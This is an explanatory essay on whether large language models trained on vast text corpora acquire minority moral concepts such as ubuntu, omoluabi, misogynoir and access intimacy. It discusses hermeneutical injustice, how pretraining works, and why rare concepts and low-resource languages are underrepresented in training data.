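# Do large text corpora give language models moral concepts that no single person knows?

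## Minority moral concepts and how a language model learns from text

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn to write from enormous collections of text. These collections hold more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they include activists' blogs, journals of regional philosophy and the forums of communities that most people never come across, as well as newspapers and encyclopedias. Some people draw the hopeful conclusion that a model trained on nearly everyone's writing may contain moral ideas that almost nobody has met. Such a model could then offer the right idea to a person who cannot put a bad experience into words, or to the people who decide what values an AI system should have.

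Minority moral concepts are ideas for judging conduct, character or treatment that a small community or tradition uses and that outsiders seldom know. "Small" is relative to the whole of the written internet, and some of these communities have millions of people. For a language model to learn such a concept from text, the training collection must include text that explains or uses it, and training must store something of it in the model. The model must then be able to produce the idea when asked, and not just its name.

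### Word, concept and theory

The same word can have unrelated meanings. "Ubuntu" names a southern African moral ideal and also a popular computer operating system, so many pages that contain the word have nothing to do with ethics.

*Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (Clanchy 2023) presents a useful account from the philosopher Rachel Fraser, in which a concept works through the inferences people make with it. Some inferences lead into the concept, as when someone hears the facts of a case and concludes that it was theft. Others lead out of it, from "it was theft" to "he owes her the money". An inference belongs to a person's version of the concept if that person makes it easily and the people around them accept it as legitimate. So two people can use the same word but have somewhat different concepts.

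A theory goes further because it is a claim about what makes something fall under the concept and why that matters. People who agree on nearly every case of theft still argue about what property is.

### Four minority moral concepts

Ubuntu is an ideal of humanness, and no one person coined it. *Ubuntu in a post-apartheid South African context* gives the traditional definition as a proverb in two languages, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu* and *motho ke motho ka batho ba bangwe*. It is usually translated as "a person is a person through other persons", meaning that people become more or less fully human by how they treat others and belong with them. The idea entered South African law at the end of apartheid. The drafters of the interim Constitution of 1993 wrote of "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation". In *The State versus T Makwanyane and M Mchunu* (1995), justices of the Constitutional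 Court of South Africa drew on ubuntu to argue against the death penalty. The court abolished the penalty unanimously, and each justice wrote a separate opinion (Death Penalty Information Center, 2025).

Ubuntu also best illustrates how far a theory can differ from its concept. Metz (2017), in *Toward an African Moral Theory (Revised Edition)*, remarks that writers on African ethics have done relatively little to state and defend one basic norm of right action, and he set out to supply one. According to Anthony Oyowe, Metz surveyed ways to turn the proverb into a principle, rejected several, and settled on the view that acts are right to the extent that they produce harmony and reduce discord. By 2022, Metz had revised the principle and based it on respect for people's capacity to take part in harmonious relationships.

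Critics have challenged Metz's result and his method. Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, points out that Metz both explains what the value is and builds a moral theory on it. She questions in what sense the theory is African, and whether a single value can ground human rights. Futter, in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, applies the same method to *sophrosyne*, the ancient Greek ideal of self-control and soundness of mind, and argues that it gives a distorted picture. If ubuntu is a virtue, he says, a search for a principle of right action will never establish whether it is one virtue among several, the most basic one, or virtue as a whole. Someone who had learned about ubuntu only from English-language philosophy journals could easily mistake Metz's principle for ubuntu itself, and a language model trained on those journals could make the same mistake.

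Omoluabi is the Yoruba word for a person of good character. Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, most of them in south-western Nigeria, so the concept is obscure only to outsiders. It comes from oral tradition. A common derivation of the word is "child of the master of character", from *iwa*, the Yoruba for character. Academic treatments often start from the Yoruba scholar Wande Abimbola, who wrote in the 1970s about good character in the verses of Ifa, the Yoruba system of divination. They list qualities such as careful speech, respect for others, truthfulness, courage and hard work. The word describes the whole person, and neither money nor a title is enough to make someone an omoluabi. A well-known proverb, *iwa l'ewa*, means "character is beauty". In the 2010s the government of Osun State in Nigeria called the state *Ipinle Omoluabi*, the land of the omoluabi.

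The scholar Moya Bailey coined the word "misogynoir" in 2008 for the anti-Black, racist misogyny that Black women experience, and she and the blogger Trudy wrote about it online from 2010, according to *On misogynoir* (Bailey and Trudy, 2018). The word joins "misogyny" to *noir*, the French for "black". In the podcast interview *Dissecting Digital Futures and the Proliferation of Misogynoir*, Bailey explains that she came up with it while writing her dissertation, and that she liked *noir* for its associations with film, since much of what she had in mind happens in images and media.

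Her first scholarly case was the South African runner Caster Semenya. In August 2009 Semenya, then eighteen, won the women's 800 metres at the World Championships, and newspapers around the world debated whether she was a woman. Athletics officials had ordered further tests, telling her they were a drug test, and the results leaked. In *Misogynoir in Medical Media*, Bailey compares her with Sarah Gronert, a white tennis player whom coaches and players harassed that year on the same suspicion. The controversy over Gronert stayed within tennis. When Bailey searched a database for sportswomen who had faced such doubts, Semenya's name brought up more than a hundred times the listings of anyone else's. The comparison is rough, since Semenya was a world champion and Gronert was not among the top players. Still, it shows why the concept is useful, because sexism alone does not explain the gap between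 the two women, and racism alone does not explain why people doubted Semenya's sex in particular.

Bailey has continued to apply the word to new cases, including Black women's health during the Covid-19 pandemic, in MIT News' *3 Questions*, and the public's indifference when Russia detained the basketball player Brittney Griner, in *Murmurations*. Other writers have used it for all women of colour, and Bailey objects to that. The word is no longer obscure. By the time her book *Misogynoir Transformed* appeared in 2021, the word had a Wikipedia page and had featured on *The Daily Show* and CNN. Bailey and Trudy complain that many people took it up without saying where it came from.

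The term "access intimacy" comes from Mia Mingus, a writer and organiser in the disability justice movement. In her 2011 blog post *Access Intimacy*, she wrote that as a physically disabled woman she had been struggling to name a certain kind of closeness, and she offered the term only as "an initial naming". The Longmore Institute's *Longmore Lecture 2017 Recap* (2017) quotes her definition of it as the "elusive, hard to describe feeling when someone else 'gets' your access needs". The feeling can arise in a moment with a stranger or grow over years.

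Access intimacy differs from access in the sense of ramps and captions, and either can exist without the other. Valentine (2020), in *Shifting the Weight of Inaccessibility*, imagines a friend who invites you to a concert and assures you that the venue is accessible. The ticket page has no option for your needs, so you send customer service detailed questions and wait two days for a helpful reply. Even if the evening then goes smoothly and every access need is met, your friend made the plan first and fitted you in afterwards, while you did all the checking and worrying alone. Mingus also allows that two people may try as hard as they can to make something accessible, fail, and still have access intimacy. According to Hussain, in *Access Intimacy*, the other person does not need a political understanding of disability. The BC Society of Transition Houses' *Perspectives from Disability Advocates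 Mia Mingus on Access Intimacy* (2024) recommends the idea to people who support survivors of violence, as a help in building safety with disabled survivors.

### When the concept is missing, and for whom

In Beitiks's *An Interview with Mia Mingus*, Mingus says that she began by writing what she "was looking and longing for and couldn't find". Such a search can result from what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, the harm of being unable to make one's experience understood because one's group has had too little part in shaping the concepts that a society shares.

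Her main example is Carmita Wood, whose story she takes from a memoir by Susan Brownmiller. Wood worked in the physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor kept brushing against her breasts and once cornered her in an elevator and kissed her. She asked for a transfer, the university refused, and she resigned. When she applied for unemployment insurance, a claims investigator asked why she had left. She could say only that her reasons were personal, and he denied her claim. In 1975 she told the story to Lin Farley, a colleague who ran a consciousness-raising group, and several of Farley's students had had similar experiences. The group decided to hold a public speak-out and needed a name for the behaviour to use in the publicity. Someone suggested "sexual harassment", and the others agreed at once.

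Clanchy sets out Fricker's account as four conditions. A person has an interest in making something about themselves intelligible to someone. The attempt fails because of a gap in the concepts that nearly everyone can draw on. The gap exists because society has kept some group out of the work that makes and spreads concepts, such as journalism, law, politics and scholarship. The person belongs to that group. Fricker argues that the gap in Wood's case existed because men dominated this work and had no interest in producing a concept that would have counted against them.

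Clanchy wants to drop the fourth condition. In Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, Joe tries to report a stalker, but the policeman hangs up because he takes "harassment" to mean only threats, injury or damage to property. Joe is white, male and educated, and the missing concept still harms him. If Clanchy is right, the people who could benefit from better shared concepts include many outside the groups that had no say in forming the existing ones.

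Fraser's account of inference also shows that Wood's claim depended on what the investigator would infer from her words. "He made me feel uncomfortable" would not have led the investigator to conclude that she deserved her insurance, while "he sexually harassed me" might well have. A chatbot that gives a user the right term helps in a dispute only as far as the other party knows what follows from it.

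When Wood faced the investigator, neither of them had the concept, and almost nobody else did. Soon afterwards a small group in Ithaca had it, but the rest of the country did not. The philosopher Trystan Goetze calls this second situation hermeneutical dissent, in which marginalised groups have made their own tools for understanding their experience and the wider society lacks them. Gaile Pohlhaus argues that the wider society goes on lacking them because people in dominant positions often refuse to take them up, a refusal she calls willful hermeneutical ignorance. Robin Dembroff makes a related complaint about "genderqueer", a term for people whose gender is neither simply man nor simply woman. The communities that use the term have developed concepts and practices to go with it, but others have failed to spread these or analyse them charitably.

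Researchers who study online communities can be outsiders to them. Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, argue that such researchers tend to translate members' terms into their field's vocabulary, which can devalue the original terms. The paper is mainly about transgender women, for whom "transmisogyny" is one such term.

The optimistic argument about language models is strongest where a community already has the concept. Its members have often written about it, and a model might pass their idea on to people who would never have found that writing. Where nobody has the concept yet, no text explains it, though complaints, diaries and court records may describe the experience repeatedly. Saying that a model could invent the concept from those descriptions is a much larger claim than saying it can remember what it was trained on. Pohlhaus's point is also a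 reason not to expect too much where the concept does exist, because supplying an idea helps people who have never encountered it much more than people who have encountered it and dismissed it.

### From text to model

A language model first trains on a body of text called its pretraining corpus, which runs to trillions of words for the largest models. Software splits this text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. "Access" is common enough to be a single token in most systems. "Misogynoir" usually becomes several tokens, and the software may split a Yoruba word such as "omoluabi" at points that don't match its meaningful parts in Yoruba.

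The model itself is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, together with a fixed recipe for calculating with them. The parameters start out random, and pretraining is the process that sets them. The steps are simple, though they repeat an immense number of times:

1. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus, for example "when someone else gets your access".
2. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
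3. The training program looks up the token that did come next, here "needs", and works out a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 1 in 100 costs about 4.6, and a probability of 1 in 2 costs about 0.7.
4. The program calculates, for each parameter, which direction of change would have lowered the penalty, and moves it a tiny distance that way.

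These steps adjust parameters shared by every passage in the corpus, rather than storing the sentence as a record. A passage has a lasting effect only if the adjustments from other passages don't undo its own. "Access needs" is a stock phrase in writing about disability, so a model could confidently predict "needs" without having learned anything about intimacy. Predicting a sentence well is therefore weak evidence of having learned the idea in it, and separate tests are needed to find out whether models acquire such concepts.

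After pretraining, a language model continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have people or other programs rate its replies, and adjust the model's parameters again to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it can still affect whether a concept learned in pretraining ever appears in conversation.

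The prompt is everything the model receives when someone uses it, including the user's question, the earlier conversation, instructions from the company that runs the service, and any documents or search results. Reading a prompt ordinarily leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A user who pastes Mingus's post into the prompt may get a sensible discussion of access intimacy even if the parameters hold no trace of it. That is useful, but it doesn't help people who have never heard of the post, and they are the people the optimists have in mind. Web search only partly solves this problem, because the model or the user must first think of something to search for.

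### Why most words are rare

In the first half of the twentieth century the linguist George Kingsley Zipf described a regularity in word counts that now bears his name. Rank the words of a text from the commonest down, and the number of occurrences falls roughly in proportion to the rank. In symbols, f(r) ≈ C/r, where r is the rank and C is the count of the commonest word. Suppose that the commonest word in some text occurs 60,000 times and that the rule holds exactly, with fractions rounded down:

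| Rank of the word | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 6 |
| 60,000 | 1 |

The whole text then comes to about 670,000 words. The hundred most common words make up nearly half of it. Every word from rank 30,001 to 60,000 occurs exactly once, so half of the vocabulary accounts for less than five per cent of the text. These many rare words are called the long tail.

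Real texts follow the rule only approximately, but the overall pattern is reliable and holds as the text grows. If the text grows until the most common word occurs 60 million times, a word that used to occur once will occur a thousand times, but the rule also predicts 30 million new words that occur once each. A bigger corpus therefore gives more examples of any given rare word, but it always contains new rare words too. How many occurrences a model needs before it stores something has to be determined by experiment.

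Zipf's law describes word frequencies, which can overstate or understate how much a corpus contains about a moral concept. Pages about the operating system inflate the count for "ubuntu", and people can use "misogynoir" in a hashtag thousands of times without explaining it. "Access intimacy" is an unusual pair of common words, so counting each word separately doesn't show how often the phrase appears. A disabled writer may also describe exactly what Mingus described, years before or after her post, without using the term, so a search for the term would miss the idea.

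## Knowledge that no single person holds, and the argument that a model holds it

The claim that a language model contains moral ideas no single person knows may mean that somebody knows each idea but nobody knows them all. It may instead mean that nobody fully understands even one such idea alone, because speakers rely on each other for parts of its meaning. Or it may mean that the ingredients of an idea are already in print but nobody has put them together. A model would have to do something different in each case to be useful.

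A woman who uses a wheelchair might have a colleague who always checks for steps and accessible toilets before he suggests a place for lunch. He never mentions having checked, and he doesn't sigh when a broken lift ruins the plan. She feels closer to him than to friends she has known for twenty years, and she can't say why. Her feeling fits what Mia Mingus named "access intimacy" in 2011, but the woman has never come across the term.

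### Scattered knowledge

The classic account of scattered knowledge is an economics paper, Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). It argues that no single mind ever has all the facts a planner would need to run an economy. They exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" among separate people. Hayek granted that a committee of experts might gather the best scientific knowledge, but not what a shipper knows about half-empty voyages or what somebody on the spot knows about an idle machine. In his view, markets can work without anyone having all this knowledge because prices pass on just enough of it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economise on it, though hardly any of them know why.

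Moral concepts are scattered in a similar way. Mingus's readers know the concept of access intimacy, Yoruba speakers know omoluabi, and few people know both. The woman in the example hasn't read Mingus. Many people could tell her what she wants to know, but she doesn't know whom to ask, or that there is anything to ask about.

Hayek's argument is awkward for the optimists, though, because he was opposing people who hoped to collect everyone's knowledge in one place. He thought knowledge of local circumstances could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter to a decision. He wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". A company that compresses text from everywhere into one model looks more like the central authority than like the market. One point in the optimists' favour is that a definition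 stays useful much longer than a fact about a half-empty ship, which is useless within a week. Mingus's post is as usable now as it was in 2011. But a community's sense of when a concept applies, and when using it would be tactless or wrong, is closer to Hayek's local knowledge, and people may never write it down.

### Relying on other people for the meaning

In *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. But when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because other people could tell the trees apart and his use of the word depended on them. Most people who wear gold likewise rely on a few experts to test whether something is gold. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

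Tyler Burge took the idea further in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagined a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one day tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge concluded that the man had held a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some private notion that covers thighs. If he had grown up where people used "arthritis" for such pains too, he would have had a different concept, even if everything inside his head had been the same. On this view, a person's concepts depend partly on the people around them.

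Suppose the woman does see the words "access intimacy" in a comment thread and assumes they apply only to romantic partners. Burge would say she is already thinking about access intimacy and is mistaken about it. Mingus's readers could correct her by telling her that it can arise with a stranger. People who use "misogynoir" for the mistreatment of any woman of colour likewise have Moya Bailey's concept and are mistaken about it, if they would accept her objection. If they know about her objection and keep using the word that way, it is less clear whether they are misusing her concept or have formed a different one.

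The theory works best for words with recognised experts. A doctor can settle what arthritis is, but for ubuntu the possible authorities include judges, philosophers, elders and ordinary speakers, and they don't agree. The dispute over Metz's principle is partly about who gets to say what ubuntu means.

A pretraining corpus mixes the experts' usage with everyone else's, and next-word training by itself treats a sentence by Bailey like one by a journalist who picked up her word last week. If loose uses outnumber careful ones, the model will tend to predict the loose use, unless the surrounding text indicates which kind it is or post-training corrects it. So a model could draw on far more uses of a concept than any one speaker has heard and still end up with a worse version of it than a well-informed speaker has. The man with the sore thigh also had a doctor who could correct him, while a chatbot's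 mistake about access intimacy goes to someone who has no way of noticing it.

### Published but never put together

Raynaud's syndrome makes the blood vessels of the fingers and toes constrict in the cold. In the mid-1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared 25 medical articles concerning the claim that fish oil in the diet changes the blood in certain ways with 34 articles on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. The two groups did not cite each other, and nobody had published the conclusion that fish oil might help these patients. Swanson published it in 1986 and called such a conclusion "undiscovered public knowledge".

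The reasoning is that if A causes B, and B relieves C, then A may relieve C. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a later trial in which researchers at Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson quoted their finding that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure" as support for his wider claim that unconnected literatures can be a source of new knowledge. One small trial is modest support for the treatment and only one case in favour of the method.

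A moral concept could also be implicit in published writing, though not in the same way as the fish oil connection. Suppose that by 2005, before Mingus's post, some disabled writers had described the relief of being with a friend who simply knows, and others the exhaustion of always having to ask. No chain of reasoning leads from one set of accounts to the other, so somebody had to notice that they were about the same thing and name it. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists several forms of undiscovered public knowledge, including undrawn conclusions, as with fish oil, and the combined weight of many weak pieces of evidence. An unnamed moral concept is closer to the second form, and harder to search for, because the accounts need not share a technical term such as "blood viscosity" that would link them.

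### What a model adds to a library

A large library already holds more than any person knows. Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, pointed out that public knowledge leaves out much of what individuals know but can also include things that nobody alive knows, such as a discovery published a hundred years ago that no living person has read about. So a corpus can easily contain ideas that no single person knows, but a library that contains them may still not help the woman.

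Her difficulty is finding the right page. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, compares language models to the paper catalogues that libraries used to keep, and calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". A card catalogue files books by author, title and subject. The woman doesn't know the author or title, and the subject heading for disability would lead her to whole shelves of books. A keyword search covers the full text, but she would have to guess Mingus's words. She would type something about a colleague who checks for steps, and the post uses the phrase "access needs".

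A newer method lets her search by meaning, so she can find a passage that shares none of her words. A program turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It turns her description into a list as well and looks for the stored passages whose lists are closest. The usual measure of closeness between two lists a and b is the cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common.

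This kind of search needs a stored copy of the documents, and it returns Mingus's own post with her name on it. A chatbot that answers without searching has only its parameters to work from. The exact words of the woman's question have probably never appeared in any corpus. On Shalizi's account, the model can still respond sensibly because training has fitted the parts that determine which different-looking contexts count as similar. Statisticians call this smoothing. Shalizi adds that smoothing also determines which distinctions make no difference, which is part of the reason models lose detail.

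So the process that could take her from her own words to Mingus's idea could also take her to a different one. Her description resembles what disability activists have written about access intimacy, but it also resembles much more writing about considerate colleagues, adjustments at work, and falling in love. She might instead get a kind paragraph about gratitude or advice on whether to ask him out.

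Even so, a chatbot can do more than an embedding search alone. It can ask the woman a follow-up question, explain how access intimacy differs from ordinary thoughtfulness, and work through her own lunches as an example. But if it answers without naming Mingus, it fails to credit her, as Bailey and Trudy say others failed to credit them. It also leaves the woman without the community that could correct her.

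### Sixty years of reading

Someone who reads for an hour a day at 300 words a minute gets through about 6.6 million words a year, or about 394 million in sixty years. In 2023, Meta reported that it had pretrained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens. An English token is usually estimated at about three quarters of a word, so that corpus contains about 1.5 trillion words, roughly 3,800 times what that person would read in sixty years. Newer corpora can be much larger, and Meta reported more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 a year later.

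The difference matters most for rare concepts. Suppose that 200 pages in the 2-trillion-token corpus explain a particular concept. If a person's sixty years of reading were a random sample of 1/3,800 of that corpus, they would have roughly a one in twenty chance (200 ÷ 3,800) of reading even one of those pages. They would come across about fifty of a thousand equally rare concepts, while the training program goes through the pages on all thousand.

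People don't read at random. A disabled woman who follows disability politics has a far better chance than one in twenty of finding Mingus, and a Yoruba child can learn what an omoluabi is without reading anything. The calculation fits best for outsiders to a subject, like the woman in the example, who is disabled but doesn't follow disability politics. It also counts only the text a model is trained on, and doesn't measure how much of that text has a lasting effect on the parameters.

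Reading thousands of lifetimes' worth of text does not make a model neutral either. Most of that text is what people put on the web, so the model still has a particular perspective. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, object to chat interfaces that present a model as having a god's-eye view because it has taken in more than any person could. They say that no such view exists, and that it is useful to make clear which particular perspective an answer offers.

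### The optimistic argument, step by step

With these distinctions, the optimists' case comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. People have written the concept down, and the pretraining corpus includes text that explains it or shows it in use (coverage).
2. Training stores the concept in the model's parameters (encoding).
3. A question can bring it out, including a question from someone who doesn't know its name (recall).
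4. What comes out is good enough to use, so that the model can apply the concept to a new case roughly as its community would (grasp).
5. Therefore a model can offer people moral concepts that they lack.

All four premises have to be true of the same concept. If each held for 80 per cent of minority moral concepts, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). But the premises are unlikely to be independent. Each is probably less likely to hold for a concept with very little text about it and more likely to hold for one that newspapers have taken up. If so, more than 41 per cent of the concepts would meet all four premises, but mostly the better-known ones. Showing that a model handles "sexual harassment" perfectly would therefore be little evidence of how well it handles "access intimacy".

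The word "can" in the conclusion allows a modest reading and an ambitious one. On the modest reading, models sometimes offer people moral concepts those people lack, as when a chatbot explains misogynoir to a fourteen-year-old. Hardly anyone would doubt that this happens. On the ambitious reading, models hold minority moral concepts quite generally and produce them when the concepts would help. Much of the enthusiasm is for the ambitious reading, but the examples that come easily to mind support only the modest one.

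The optimists have a good reply: a concept can be common in the corpus and still be new to the user. Most people lack many ideas that are well known to others living nearby. If a model reliably held only the few thousand moral concepts that its corpus covers well, it could still surprise nearly everyone who used it. This version of the argument gives up the claim that the model holds concepts hardly anyone knows, and is much easier to defend.

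They could also require less in premise 4. If the chatbot gives the woman the term "access intimacy," Mingus's name, and a rough idea of why the term might fit, she can read the post herself and decide, even if the chatbot's account is flawed. This works only when the concept has an author or a text to point to and the user looks it up. It would work less well for omoluabi, which comes from oral tradition.

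### Two versions of the hope

Shalizi's comparison with card catalogues expands on a paper he co-wrote in *Science*, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. In it, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are better understood as a new way for people to use information that others have gathered than mainly as intelligent agents, and compare them to print, markets and bureaucracies. A price, an election result and a figure for national income each reduce an enormous amount of individual knowledge to something usable, but lose a lot of detail. Large models do the same for written culture. In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

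This helps the optimists answer an obvious objection, that a program without a body can't know what it is like to depend on other people for access. On Farrell and colleagues' account, it doesn't have to know. The woman would be hearing indirectly from Mingus and her readers, and all that matters is whether their idea reaches her intact.

They also say models could find patterns in human culture that are "invisible to any particular human". They imagine groups of models with different perspectives that debate each other and help identify gaps in human expertise. These are suggestions about systems people might build. In the same paper, they say developers have mostly trained models to repeat routine information as helpful assistants.

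The paper makes the best case for models as a store of human culture, but it also contains what may be the best objection to the optimistic argument. Because training rewards accuracy on average, large models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their data and least accurate about what is rare or new. Farrell and Shalizi put it more bluntly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they write that models achieve good average performance by doing worse in rare situations, including those that small groups of people face, and may give no sign that they are doing worse. Minority moral concepts are rare by definition, which is a reason to expect models to be least reliable about them.

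*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) comes closer to the woman's situation. Most of the paper is about harm. One example is a set of Midjourney images in which a time traveller takes selfies with Native Americans, Japanese feudal warriors and others, and everyone beams at the camera like a modern American. But the last part proposes using generative AI against hermeneutical injustice, by helping to supply the concepts people need to understand each other and to put their experiences into words. A chatbot could suggest other ways to interpret what happened to someone, find similar stories from history, or share other users' experiences with their consent. Kay and colleagues say this is no substitute for meeting and organising, which is how marginalised groups build their concepts, but they think it could give confidence to somebody who is cut off from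 their community.

This proposal is sensible and limited. Kay and colleagues give it a few paragraphs and didn't test it. One of their reasons for hope is weaker than the rest. They suggest that models are "alien" enough to be less bound by our existing interpretations, for better or worse, but they say in the same passage that models absorb many of our cultural biases from their training text. The smiling warriors are a fair example of this. Kay and colleagues' worry about post-training is more convincing. They argue that companies use it to turn a model into their own ideal of an obedient assistant, which narrows the range of voices the model would otherwise produce.

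### A wider vocabulary for an AI's values

Some people also draw a conclusion about what an AI system should value. The people who write its guidelines know only a few moral traditions well. Even twenty people who each read for sixty years, with no overlap, would cover only about half of one per cent of the corpus described above. If the model holds moral concepts that its designers have never encountered, perhaps the designers could specify its values in that richer vocabulary instead of their own.

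Anthropic, which makes Claude, comes close to this view in the constitution it published for its models in January 2026. It describes the accumulated human record of culture, history, philosophy and practice, which Claude can draw on through its training, as a better ethical resource than anything the company could write. Anthropic gives this as a reason not to limit the model's ethics to a short document, and doesn't claim that the model knows small traditions in particular well.

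Pock, Ye and Moore, in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, draw on philosophy of language. They argue that societies build up moral concepts through discourse, and that a model's training text records that discourse, so a model picks up the general structure of moral talk even if it holds no particular moral view. They give religious, libertarian, hedonist and radical answers to the question of whether gay marriage is acceptable, all of which they think a model could produce. They also ask what people lose by forcing models to align with one set of moral judgements, and compare this to the conditioning of Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*, who feels sick at the sight of violence without understanding why it is wrong. "Grasp" means less for them than it does in premise 4, since producing four familiar outlooks on request falls short of applying access intimacy as disabled people do. They also rely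 on an analogy with how societies form concepts and don't test whether models form them the same way.

Kay and colleagues share part of the motive. They see a high risk of hermeneutical injustice when dominant groups alone write the rules of value alignment, the process of making an AI system behave according to chosen values. But they propose involving a wide and representative sample of people, and do not suggest asking the model.

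I think they are right, because the second conclusion needs more support than the first. When a chatbot tells the woman about access intimacy, she can compare the idea with her own experience and drop it if it doesn't fit. If designers write a model's version of omoluabi into the guidelines for another system, they may all be unable to tell that it is wrong, and the mistake then affects every user. Even with a longer list of concepts, someone still has to choose which to use and settle conflicts between them, because the corpus also contains the concepts of honour that many communities have used to justify terrible things. The model's list could help designers find traditions they have overlooked, so that they can ask people who belong to them.

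### Concepts that nobody has yet

The four premises suit a concept that a community already has and has written about. Premise 1 was false in Carmita Wood's case. To help in a case like hers, a model would have to put together a concept from scattered material, which is closer to what Swanson did.

Fürst (2023), in *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice*, offers a model of how victims can build a concept, and uses Wood's case to illustrate it. She argues that anyone who has an experience and pays attention to it already has an idea of what it feels like, which philosophers call a phenomenal concept. Victims can't pass that feeling on to someone else, but they can compare it with similar experiences and describe what caused it. If the listeners recognise the experience, the group arrives at a shared concept, the experience that this sort of behaviour typically causes in people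 like us.

The group then looks for what Fürst calls a public concept, which people can learn without having had the experience. It often starts from related concepts. In Ithaca the women first considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job". A group can also extend an existing concept, as Fürst thinks may have happened when "bullying" spread from schools to workplaces.

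A language model could plausibly help with some of this by finding accounts by strangers that seem to describe the same thing, which might give an isolated person the discovery that Wood and the others made when they met. Kay and colleagues sketch a similar system for finding text that unfairly discredits a group. Members of the group supply examples, an embedding search looks for similar passages in a large corpus, and the members judge the results. The same method could search for accounts of an experience that has no name. A model could also suggest names, and it would probably come up with "intimidation" and "coercion" quickly.

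Wood's case shows where this would run into difficulty. One of the women at that first meeting recalled that they had all been through something similar and "none of us had ever told anyone before". Unlike Swanson's 59 articles, which were in medical journals, these women's accounts were not in print, so even a far more capable model trained on everything published by the end of 1974 would have lacked them. Some published text described men behaving as Wood's professor did, but much of it would have treated the behaviour as flirting. Fürst observes that a bare description of what a man did, such as trying to kiss someone, allows that reading because it omits the threat and unease that show it was wrong. A model that relied on the most similar passages might well have excused the professor's behaviour as flirting.

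It is more realistic now to hope that a model could help people find a missing concept, because people describe their lives in public far more than they did in 1974. An experience that has no name today may already have thousands of anonymous posts about it. But this would work only if somebody has written about the experience.

Someone would have to check whatever the model proposed. Doctors could test fish oil on patients. The nearest equivalent for a moral concept is to ask the people it is meant to describe whether it fits, and then to see whether it helps them make their case to people like the claims investigator. If a model had suggested "sexual intimidation" in 1975, it would have been close, but the women had thought of that term themselves and it didn't seem quite right to them.

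## Which moral vocabularies reach the training text

The optimistic argument depends first on the corpus containing the moral concepts people use. A concept may be missing because people never write it down, or write it only on paper, in a private group, or in a language with little text online. A crawler may also miss the page, or the people who build the corpus may discard it.

### Speech, paper and private groups

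A Yoruba grandmother who tells a boy that no omoluabi speaks to his elders like that is using a moral concept without leaving any text. Some languages have almost no written text at all. *Oral to Web* (2026) describes data collected on 42 "zero resource" languages of Bangladesh. Fieldworkers used a template of 475 words, along with sentences to translate, and collected a median of 420 words per language. The largest collection, for Khyang, has 3,911 entries, and the one for Soura has 1,217. That is enough for a small dictionary, but word lists and verb tables don't show what speakers admire or resent in one another, so a language's first digital text may not convey its moral concepts.

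English has a similar gap between speech and text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied how 12 open pretraining corpora represent African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They ran 16 automatic filters over transcripts of recorded conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics, and 11 of the filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so the African American Language in corpora is mostly lyrics and posts. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

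Crawlers miss other concepts because people discuss them in private or record them only on paper. Lin Farley's group in Ithaca talked in a room, and a similar group today might use a private Facebook group or a WhatsApp thread. Many newsletters and pamphlets from older movements were never digitized. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, reports that models do worse on the history of communities whose records were digitized late or unevenly. The newest concepts are probably the hardest to find, because a group usually tries out a word among people it trusts before anyone publishes it. Some groups will want to keep their words private, and they have every right to.

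### Languages with little text

Bengali and English have roughly comparable numbers of native speakers, but *Structural Silence* (2026) puts the ratio of English to Bengali tokens in major training resources at about 67 to 1. The gap is wider for African languages. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports a collection of about 19 billion tokens in 40 languages, roughly one per cent of the 2 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 2. Hausa has 1.54 billion tokens, but most of the 40 languages have fewer than 250 million each, and Luganda has 121 million. At the English rate of three quarters of a word per token, someone who read for an hour a day could finish the Luganda collection in about fourteen years. In practice it would take less time, because tokenizers tend to split African words into more pieces. It is therefore not obvious that a model has read more Luganda than a person could.

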